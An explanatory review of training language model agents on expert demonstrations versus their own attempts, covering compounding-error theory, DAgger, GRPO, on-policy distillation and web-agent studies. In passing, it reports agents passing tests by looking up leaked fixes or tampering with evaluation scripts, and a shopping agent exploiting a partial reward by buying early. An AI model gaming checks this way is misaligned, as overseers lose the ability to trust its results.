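# Training language model agents on expert trajectories or on their own attempts

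## Two ways to train an agent: copying an expert and practising

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. A language model agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many turns. In each turn, the model calls a tool or issues a command, reads the result, and chooses its next step. Developers build agents to repair software, browse websites, operate desktop programs and call online services.

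The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model to predict internet text rarely produces a competent agent. Developers therefore train the model further in one of two broad ways. They have it copy recorded runs by a person or a stronger model, or they let it attempt tasks in a live environment and train it on those attempts. A suspected weakness of copying is that an agent that makes a mistake may land in a situation none of its examples covered, and then make another. It is hard to judge how much this matters on long tasks without specifying exactly what each method trains on.

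### A bug fix in six turns

In an invented but typical job, a function in a small Python library turns seconds into readable text, and a user complains that it shows 3,600 seconds as "60 min" instead of "1 h". The agent receives the complaint and a copy of the code. On its first turn it searches the code for the function's name and gets back a file and a line number. On the second it prints that file, which contains the condition `seconds > 3600`. On the third it writes and runs a three-line script that reproduces the problem by printing "60 min". On the fourth it changes `>` to `>=`. On the fifth it reruns the script, which now prints "1 h", and runs the library's tests, which pass. On the sixth it submits the change as a patch. A separate program then runs tests that the agent never saw, and the attempt counts as a success if they pass.

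The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for evaluating models, describes the same loop for real bug reports, in which the agent runs commands to explore the code, edits the source files and then produces a patch. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompt, the tools and the format of actions, and it affects performance. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that agents of that time struggled with a plain Linux shell, even when editing a few lines of a file, and introduced a special interface for them. As models improved, *mini-swe-agent*, a later and much smaller scaffold, dropped nearly all of this interface and kept only the shell.

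Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, give a notation that fits the example. Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the agent's action on turn $t$ and $o_t$ for the observation that the environment returns. An action is everything the model writes on one turn, usually some reasoning followed by a command, so it consists of many tokens. The state is what the next action depends on:

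$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Before the fourth turn of the bug fix, the state includes the complaint, three thoughts with their commands, and three outputs. The files on disk are strictly part of the state too, since they affect what the next command returns. But if every run starts from the same copy of the code, the commands so far largely determine the files, so the history can represent the whole state.

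A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt, $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$. The number of turns $T$ is the horizon. Here $T = 6$, while Li and colleagues allow up to 100. The outcome reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the final result passes the check and 0 otherwise.

### Copying

Behaviour cloning trains the student (the model in training) to raise the probability of the expert's actions in the states that the expert visited. With $\pi_e$ for the expert, $\pi_\theta$ for the student with parameters $\theta$, and $m_t$ for the number of tokens in action $a_t$, the loss is

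$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_e}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid s_t,\, a_{t,<j}\right)\right]$$

For each token the expert wrote, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the expert did something the student was unlikely to do.

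The sum runs over the agent's tokens only. The student reads the file listing from turn two as part of the state, but the listing's tokens add nothing to the loss. *IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026), the technical report on an open-weight model for command-line work, describes this masking, in which the loss covers the model's responses, including tool calls, but not the user's instructions or the tools' output. The environment writes those tokens when the agent is at work, so the agent doesn't need to produce them.

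Expert trajectories can come from people, who are slow and expensive, or from a stronger model (the teacher), which is cheaper but makes mistakes. Developers usually deal with the mistakes by rejection sampling, which means letting the teacher attempt many tasks and keeping only the trajectories that pass a check. Li and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter coding model once on each of 2,338 bug-fixing tasks and kept the 684 runs whose patches passed the tests, about 29 percent. Because this filter keeps only tasks the teacher can solve, the hardest tasks probably drop out of the training set. An agent can also pass the tests by cheating, so IQuest Research also threw out runs in which the agent had looked up a leaked fix or tampered with the evaluation scripts.

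### Practising

On-policy training uses data generated by the current or a recent version of the student. The simplest method differs from cloning only in that the student produces the trajectories instead of the expert. The student attempts each task several times, and the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that pass the tests, using the same loss as in cloning.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, compares two versions of this method, both of which discard failed attempts. In one, the starting model generates all the attempts before training begins. In the other, the current model generates new attempts as training proceeds. The two versions did about equally well early on, when the models still resembled each other, but the one with new attempts did better later. The comparison used maths questions with a single written answer, so it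 is weak evidence about long runs with tools.

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward can use them. The aim is to raise the average reward over the student's own runs, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

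The formula does not require a model of the environment, even though the probability of a run depends on what the environment returns as well as on what the agent does. The logarithm of that probability is a sum of terms for the agent's actions and terms for the environment's observations. The observation terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they contribute nothing to the update, just as the mask excludes them in behaviour cloning.

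With a reward of 1 or 0, failed runs still have no effect, because this formula multiplies them by zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the agent normally gets on that task, and the difference is the advantage, $A$. A failed run now has a negative weight, so training lowers the probability of what the agent did in it. Subtracting the baseline also makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

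An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network, typically about as large as the student, to estimate the baseline. Shao and colleagues replaced that network with a comparison inside a group of attempts and named the result Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It works like this:

1. The student attempts the same task $G$ times.
2. A check scores every attempt, which gives rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
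3. Each attempt receives the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.
4. Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same weight $A_i$, and the parameters move accordingly.

If two of eight attempts fix the bug, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. GRPO also clips the update, which discourages large changes to a token's probability from one batch of runs. Its original form also penalises drift from a reference model.

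If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids this by using a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues trained their GRPO agents on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty for much the same reason. Every turn in an attempt also gets the same weight. If an agent finds the right file, understands the bug and then botches the edit, training makes the good search less likely along with the bad edit. Training can separate the two only by averaging over many attempts.

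On-policy distillation replaces this single verdict with a score for every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an AI laboratory, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of the game, and copying to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice seldom reaches. Distillation on the student's own runs is closer to having a strong player grade each of your moves. The student produces a trajectory; the teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote; and each token then receives the weight

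$$w_{t,j} = \log \pi_e(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j}) - \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the weight is −2.3. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the weight is +0.6. The negative of this weight, averaged over the student's own tokens, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's in the situations the student reaches.

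The teacher's score for each token measures agreement with the teacher given everything so far, not whether the task succeeds. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because the answer is entirely predictable after that reasoning.

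Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues had earlier trained models on their own output in this way in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), on tasks including school maths problems. By 2026 the method had become common in industry, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. It requires the teacher's token probabilities, so closed models that return only text cannot be used as teachers, as Li and colleagues note.

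### The same formula with three choices

These recipes have more in common than their names suggest. Shao and colleagues wrote several of them as one gradient with a different data source and a different coefficient on each token. Li and colleagues do the same for agents, turn by turn. At each round of training, every method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\, w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

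possibly with a penalty for changing too much at once. During the update the states, actions and weights count as fixed data, and only the log-probability responds to the parameters. That leaves three choices: whose states, whose actions, and what weight. The table includes DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects states that the student reaches and labels them with the expert's actions.

| Method | Whose states | Whose actions | Weight |
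|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert's | Expert's | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on own successes | Student's | Student's | 1 if the run passed, 0 if it failed |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | Advantage, positive or negative |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | Log of teacher's probability over student's |
| DAgger | Student's, often mixed with the expert's | Expert's | 1 |

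The table is most useful for seeing what an experiment can establish. Moving from behaviour cloning to DAgger changes only the states, so a gain there is fairly direct evidence that the states were the problem. Moving from reinforcement learning to on-policy distillation changes only the weight. Moving from behaviour cloning to reinforcement learning changes all three entries. If the reinforcement-learning agent does better, the cause could equally be that it trained on situations of its own making, that its own actions were easier for it to learn than the expert's, or that it had failures to learn from.

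The shared formula omits some differences, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the algorithms are identical. Behaviour cloning collects its data once, while DAgger and the on-policy methods must collect new data as the student changes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, DAgger and on-policy distillation each took five rounds of 512 bug-fixing runs, while GRPO went through its 293 tasks three times with eight attempts at each. A weight of 1 can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that is zero unless the student reproduces the expert's text exactly, and otherwise equals one divided by the probability the student gave that text. Under this reward, copying puts enormous weight on expert moves that the student would rarely make.

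### Demonstrations first, practice second

In practice, developers usually combine copying and practising. Jiang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning as the common practice wherever a reliable reward exists. For IQuest-Q1, from October 2026, for example, IQuest Research fine-tuned the model on more than 290 billion tokens, used GRPO to train specialised versions on live tasks, and then distilled four expert models into a student that started from the fine-tuned checkpoint.

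Demonstrations come first because practice needs some successes to learn from. If an agent succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts at a task, only about 15 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Demonstrations raise the success rate so that more groups contain both successes and failures to compare. They can also introduce behaviour the student would never have tried, whereas reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation can only change the frequency of behaviour the student already shows at least occasionally.

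Because of this habit, when a paper reports that reinforcement learning beat behaviour cloning, the reinforcement-learning agent has usually been through behaviour cloning already, and the baseline is the same agent before its second stage. Most published comparisons therefore measure what practice adds to copying, plus any gain that extra training alone would have produced. A direct comparison would start both methods from the same model and give them equal budgets. Li and colleagues come closer than most, since they start every recipe from the same released Qwen3 model. But Thinking Machines note that the developers of Qwen3-8B, the larger student in that study, had already trained it to follow instructions and, with reinforcement learning, to reason.

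## The compounding-error argument and its rivals

Even a fair comparison only measures how much worse copying does, not why. The usual explanation is compounding error, the idea that one mistake leads to more. Ross and Bagnell made this idea precise in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), before language model agents existed. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) still uses it to explain why cloned web agents go wrong. The mathematics is short, but it rests on assumptions that agents don't always satisfy.

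### How one mistake can cost the rest of a run

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1. The expert always picks the same action in a given state. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the student would pick a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $T$ steps. Behaviour cloning trains the student to make $\varepsilon$ small.

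Until its first mistake, the student takes the same actions as the expert and so sees the same states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. Since $\varepsilon$ carries no information about what the student does after that, the argument assumes the worst: the student loses every remaining step, which is $T-t+1$ steps including the one with the mistake. With $J$ for the expected total cost,

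$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

This bound is an upper limit on the damage, and a student that copes well in unfamiliar states will do far better. But without further assumptions, nobody can prove a much stronger bound from $\varepsilon$ alone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples in which the loss grows with $T^2$. In one, from Kääriäinen (2006), a student learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item but must later rely on its own previous output. With an error rate of 1 percent and 50 items, their formula for this example gives about 9.4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 if the student got only 1 percent of the items wrong.

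A simple agent shows the same effect. Let it depart from the expert's course with probability 0.01 at each step, and count every step spent off course as lost. If it never gets back, the expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]$$

which is 10.9 for $T = 50$. If it repairs every departure after one step, it loses only $\varepsilon T = 0.5$ steps.

| Steps in the task | Lost if never repaired | Lost if repaired after one step | Upper limit $\varepsilon T^2$ |
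|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2.0 | 400 |

If the agent never recovers from its mistakes, going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the loss by about 20. The growth then slows, because an agent can't lose more steps than the task has. At 200 steps, the upper bound on the loss is too loose to be useful.

Most agents in this field are graded pass or fail once, at the end, so the total penalty is at most 1. Imitation errors then raise the chance of failure by no more than the probability of ever leaving the expert's course, which is at most $\varepsilon T$. In the example, that probability is 39.5 percent over 50 steps, and the bound is 50 percent. The $T^2$ bound applies to tasks that penalize every bad step, such as keeping a car on the road. For a bug fix that either passes its tests or doesn't, even the worst case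 is linear in the number of steps.

### DAgger

If the trouble is that the student has never seen the states its mistakes lead to, the obvious remedy is to show it those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger, does so as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first student on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current student attempts the task. The developer may let the expert take over some of the actions, but that share must shrink towards zero over the rounds.
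3. For every state in those attempts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new student on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the student that does best on a validation test.

To see why this can bring the loss down to order $\varepsilon T$, imagine that the student begins a run and the expert finishes it. If the student hands over one step later, only one action changes hands. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\varepsilon'$ be the student's error rate in the states it reaches by itself. Each one-step delay then costs at most $u$ times the probability of an error at that step. Adding up the delays, from a run that the expert performs alone to a run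 that the student performs alone, gives

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) \;\le\; u\,\varepsilon' T$$

With $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the limit is 0.5 steps if a mistake takes one step to repair and 2.5 if it takes five. If no one can repair it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, the limit is 25 again, and DAgger has no guaranteed advantage over cloning. For a pass-or-fail task, $u$ is how much one bad action can raise the expert's own probability of failing. If an expert who normally always succeeds could still rescue 90 percent of runs after any one bad action, then $u = 0.1$ and the student's success rate is at most 5 percentage points below the expert's.

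The two error rates, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, differ. Cloning has to match the expert only in the states the expert visits, whereas DAgger must fit one student to those states and to all the unusual ones that earlier students reached, which may be harder. The guarantee also needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and each round takes work. Li and colleagues, who adapted DAgger to agents, collected a fresh batch of runs every round and asked the teacher for an action in every state. Finally, the expert has to know what to do after the student's mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation, cites evidence that a teacher model's guidance gets worse as the student's runs drift away from the teacher's own.

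Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a floating track, a human steered and the student learned to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations contained no state in which Mario stood next to an obstacle. Players trained with DAgger eventually got stuck during training, and they learned to get out because the expert supplied the right action for that situation.

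Those are clear examples of covariate shift, but in both games the student was also unlikely to match the expert because it was only a linear function of image features. The Mario expert also had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly.

### The log-loss reply

For years theorists took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning is inherently worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this doesn't follow. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models already use. Write $V$ for the expected total reward, $R_{\max}$ for the largest possible total reward, $n$ for the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ for the number of different policies the student could learn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned student satisfies

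$$V(\pi_e) - V(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; 8 R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear. (Real networks have infinitely many possible settings, and a measure of the network's complexity then replaces $\log|\Pi|$.)

The proof counts whole runs that contain a disagreement between student and expert, rather than individual disagreements. The probability that a run contains at least one is the same whether the expert or the student chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The student therefore loses at most $R_{\max}$ times that probability. The log-probability of a run's actions is the sum of their individual log-probabilities, so minimising the logarithmic loss picks the student most likely to have produced the complete demonstrations. By standard statistical results, the probability of at least one disagreement in a run then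 falls in proportion to $1/n$, however long the runs are.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. If the student uses the same parameters at every step, $\varepsilon$ can fall as $T$ grows, because a demonstration of 100 steps contains twice as many examples as one of 50. In the worked example, suppose the demonstrations bring the chance of any departure down to 39.5 percent whatever the length. The error rate is then 0.01 for 50 steps and about 0.005 for 100. Over 100 steps, an agent that never repairs a departure would lose 21.6 steps, rather than the 37.2 it would lose at an error rate of 0.01. That is about the same share of the task as in the 50-step case.

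Several conditions have to hold. The student must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly (realizability). The total reward must have a maximum, $R_{\max}$, that does not grow with the number of steps $T$. A single pass or fail at the end satisfies this with $R_{\max} = 1$, but if every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R_{\max} = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. The student must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state.

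Language model teachers usually sample their output, so that last condition normally fails. For such stochastic experts Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, whose main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward, and it is never more than $R_{\max}^2$. With pass-or-fail rewards, the bound still doesn't depend on the horizon, but halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the required number of demonstrations can grow with $T^2$, unless each action has only a small effect on the outcome.

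They also proved that, under the same conditions, no interactive method can beat these rates for every class of student. On this account, DAgger's advantage must come from some feature of the particular problem.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. They gave the student the same network architecture as the expert, with fresh random weights, so that it could in principle match the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between student and expert. The gap did grow with length in a language task where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complex, citing a rise in a rough measure of complexity based on the size of its weights. Closing more brackets is a harder problem, whereas walking for longer repeats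 the same one. Long agent tasks are probably more like the bracket task, since a bug that takes 80 turns to fix is usually a different kind of bug from one that takes six.

### When the student cannot represent the expert

The most doubtful condition for agents is realizability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, and found that the error again grows with the horizon $T$. They compare two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole runs, which is zero when the policies behave identically. Let $d$ be the distance from the expert to the best student that the network could represent. Even with unlimited demonstrations, cloning can return a student whose distance from the expert is of order $dT$, up to a maximum. Ignoring constants, a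 network that could get within 0.001 of the expert might end up at 0.05 on a 50-step task.

For example, a student might match the expert perfectly on 999 runs in 1,000 but be wrong at every step of the remaining one. The penalties in that run add up over its steps, and on a long task their sum can be so large that training instead selects a student that is slightly wrong everywhere.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this, but the only method they found that fully avoids it has to compare possible students with each other over whole runs, which is impractical for large models. Any training loss that adds up a separate term for each step can multiply the error by a factor of order $T$. The proof also covers some interactive methods, including a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step. The result for interactive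 methods is less worrying than it sounds, because the example used to prove it has no shared parameters and an exponentially small $d$.

They say realizability is likely to fail when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. A student with fewer parameters may be unable to reproduce everything the teacher computes before choosing an action. A person demonstrating a web task may also rely on information missing from the student's context, such as experience with the site, and a larger student would still lack that information. But total parameter counts alone reveal little about whether a student can match its teacher. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, while the students have 4 and 8 billion and use them all.

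*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers some experimental support from simulated robot control tasks in which the student sees only part of the state. The gap depended strongly on the horizon for cloning, and less so for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the student could match the expert, so the paper suggests that errors compound more because of the mismatch between student and expert than because of a shortage of demonstrations.

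Noisy experts may be a further problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that has access only to a corrupted version of the expert's policy. Offline imitation can still eventually find the right policy, but its difficulty grows exponentially with the horizon, while the difficulty of interactive imitation grows at most polynomially and sometimes not at all. The supporting experiments are small, but the setting is common in practice, because teacher models make mistakes and rejection sampling removes failed runs but not the mistaken steps inside successful ones.

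Theorists have started to look for weaker conditions than realizability. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions a result by Viano and colleagues, who showed that imitation can be efficient when the learner can represent the value of the expert's actions, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy.

### What compounding error predicts

In theory, therefore, errors can compound in cloned agents, but this doesn't establish that they do. If compounding is the main reason copying falls short on long tasks, experiments should show the following.

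1. The student's divergence from the expert grows along the trajectory. Later turns may simply be harder, so the useful comparison is between the student's own runs and the expert's runs at the same turn.
2. Training on the student's states helps even with the same teacher and no reward. DAgger for agents comes close to testing this, but a gain would not show that the length of the task matters. Foster and colleagues construct a task of only two steps in which the expert's opening move is random and very complicated but the second step can easily make up for a bad one. Cloning needs a great many demonstrations to copy the opening, while DAgger quickly learns the correction.
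3. The advantage of training on the student's states grows with the horizon. On its own this is weak evidence, because a model in which steps fail independently can produce the same pattern: cutting the failure rate per step from 1 to 0.5 percent raises success by about 5 points over 10 steps and 17 over 50.
4. Repairing an early mistake restores success. An experimenter can take a failed run, correct one early action, and let the same student carry on. If it now succeeds about as often as it does on that task without the mistake, the mistake caused the failure. If it soon fails in some other way, the student was probably too weak for the task to begin with.

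### Rival explanations

Practice can help an agent by making its first mistakes rarer or by reducing the harm they do. The compounding-error argument is mainly about the harm. In the 50-step example without repairs, halving the error rate to 0.005 cuts the loss from 10.9 steps to 5.9, even though the agent learns nothing about recovery. Several of the rival explanations also rely on first mistakes becoming rarer, and more than one explanation may be true at once.

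- The reward may select better actions than the expert's. Every bound above measures the student against the expert, so cloning at its best only equals the expert, while reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. *Correcting or Continuing?* notes that adding reward weights to distillation can let a student surpass its teacher. Foster and colleagues also prove that learning which actions have high value can be far easier than copying a complicated expert, though only when the learner interacts with the environment. DAgger can't account for gains of this kind, since, as Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out, the earlier interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions. Filtered cloning muddies the comparison a little, because rejection sampling uses the reward too.

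- Failed runs may be useful in themselves, and cloning makes no use of them. An agent that used to repeat the same useless command might stop because training penalised the repetition, without having learned what to do instead. Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes alone, with equal numbers of tasks and attempts, would separate the two.

- The practising agent may have had more tasks or more compute, especially when reinforcement learning comes as a second stage. The difference can also go the other way, as in Li and colleagues' study, where GRPO had far fewer tasks than the other recipes.

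- The demonstrations may have been cut short. Long trajectories often exceed the length that a developer can afford to train on. If training had stopped after the fourth turn of the six-turn bug fix, the student would never have seen an agent rerun the tests or submit a patch. It would then do badly late in its runs, much as compounding error predicts, but it would do so even if its first four turns were perfect. Cloning the complete demonstrations would be enough to fix it.

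- Cloning may generalise poorly to new tasks or tools. A student can memorise the layout of particular websites or the names of particular functions and then fail on the first turn when they change. This is also a difference between training and use, but the agent's own mistakes did not cause it. The way to check is to put the student in states that an expert reached on the new tasks. If it already does badly there, before it has had a chance to go wrong, compounding error is not the main problem.

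## Web agents: from early imitation to reinforcement learning on live sites

Web browsing is a good setting for comparing imitation with reinforcement learning, because people can easily demonstrate tasks and a program or a reader can usually judge the outcome. In two early studies, reinforcement learning added little to imitation, but some recent studies report that it roughly doubles an agent's success rate. The cause of that improvement is hard to isolate, because reinforcement learning usually gives the agent new tasks and a reward as well as new states.

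### Two early comparisons

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. On each turn the model issued one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. After at most 100 browsing actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. The team trained the models to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. No program can check a long answer, so the team also asked people to compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and used most of these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer.

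They used the reward model both to train the cloned model further with PPO and to do best-of-n selection, in which the unchanged cloned model attempted each question up to 64 times and the highest-scoring answer was kept. With the largest model, people preferred the PPO-trained version's answers to the cloned version's 58 percent of the time. They preferred the best of 64 cloned attempts 68 percent of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with selection was little better than selection alone. Nakano and colleagues had first seen a larger gap between cloning and reinforcement learning, but they closed much of it by tuning how long the cloned model trained and how randomly it sampled.

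Best-of-64 selection leaves the agent's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't make the agent less error-prone or better at recovering. Scores improved because the cloned agent already produced better runs sometimes and the reward model could pick them out. Nakano and colleagues also found that writing the answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in score than browsing did, even though browsing took many more steps. If mistakes had accumulated during browsing, one would expect browsing to account for more of the variation.

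*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent has to find and buy something that matches a written request. The reward is the share of the requested features, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, with a deduction for the wrong type of product. A task counts as a success only if the reward is 1. The researchers trained two small language models to imitate 1,012 human shopping trips, one to write search queries and the other to choose which button to click. They then trained only the second model with reinforcement learning.

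| Agent | Average score (out of 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: search for the request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Cloned | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Cloned, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Expert people | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Success fell by about two of the 500 test tasks, so reinforcement learning made no measurable difference to the success rate. But runs became about half as long, and the agent searched less and looked at fewer products. The agent did better on price and product type but chose the right size or colour less often. The reward probably explains these changes, because a purchase that satisfies most of the request earns most of the reward, so the agent can easily get a decent average by buying early.

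When Yao and colleagues skipped cloning and used reinforcement learning alone, the agent scored below the fixed rule.

### WebAgent-R1

*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. It uses WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working websites that researchers host themselves: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. In one task, the agent must find the three best-selling products of January 2023; in another, it must add a line to a forum post. A program checks the agent's answer, the final web address or the page's content, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

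The cloning data consist of 9,460 public trajectories produced by scripts rather than by a person or a model. The creators of the data listed what each site can do, invented task prototypes, and wrote a script to solve each one. A working script goes straight to its goal, so the demonstrations, like the laps in the kart game, probably contain very little recovery from mistakes. The figure of 9,460 may also overstate the amount of data. Wei and colleagues describe the data as 1,186 training samples comprising 9,460 trajectories, without explaining the difference. The ratio is about eight, which would make sense if the larger number counts individual steps.

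Wei and colleagues tested the agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-verified WebArena tasks. They used the other 647 WebArena tasks for reinforcement learning with a multi-turn version of GRPO. No task appears in both sets, but both sets use the same five sites. The cloned agent had only the script writers' prototypes, and Wei and colleagues don't address how much those overlap with the test tasks. The 647 extra tasks that the reinforcement-learning agent saw may well have resembled the test more closely than the demonstrations did.

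| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Cloned | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 44.8% |

With 165 tasks, a success rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/165}$, which is 3.1 percentage points at 20 percent and 3.7 at 33.9 percent. If the two results are treated as independent, Qwen's gain of 13.9 points has a standard error of about 4.8 points and a 95 percent interval from roughly 4 to 23 points. The gain is real, but its size is very uncertain. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably narrow the interval, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

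Llama's gain was larger, at 24.2 points with an interval from about 14 to 34, but Qwen is the cleaner comparison because Llama's starting point is unclear. Wei and colleagues began Llama's reinforcement learning from a checkpoint released with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. They don't specify whether this was the cloned model, at 20.6 percent, or WebRL's finished agent, which scores 42.4 percent in their comparison. If it was the finished agent, their own training added only four successes in 165 tasks.

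Qwen's improvement was also uneven. Its success rate rose from 16.7 to 53.3 percent on the code-hosting site and from 22.9 to 48.6 percent on the administration pages. The rate didn't change on the map site and fell from 42.1 to 26.3 percent on the forum, though the sites averaged 33 tasks each, so that drop could be due to chance.

Without the cloning stage, practice didn't improve Qwen, which started at 6.1 percent and ended slightly lower. Wei and colleagues attribute this to incomplete or badly formed actions, such as a command with a missing argument, so the agent rarely earned a reward to learn from. They ran this test only on the smaller model, but the result agrees with the WebShop result from three years earlier.

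Wei and colleagues also tried adding longer explanations to the demonstrations. A stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote one for each scripted action, and Qwen learned to copy the explanations along with the actions. This raised the success rate after cloning from 20.0 to 24.5 percent, but after reinforcement learning the agent reached only 30.3 percent, compared with 33.9 for the ordinary version. Wei and colleagues suspect that the copied reasoning limited exploration, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

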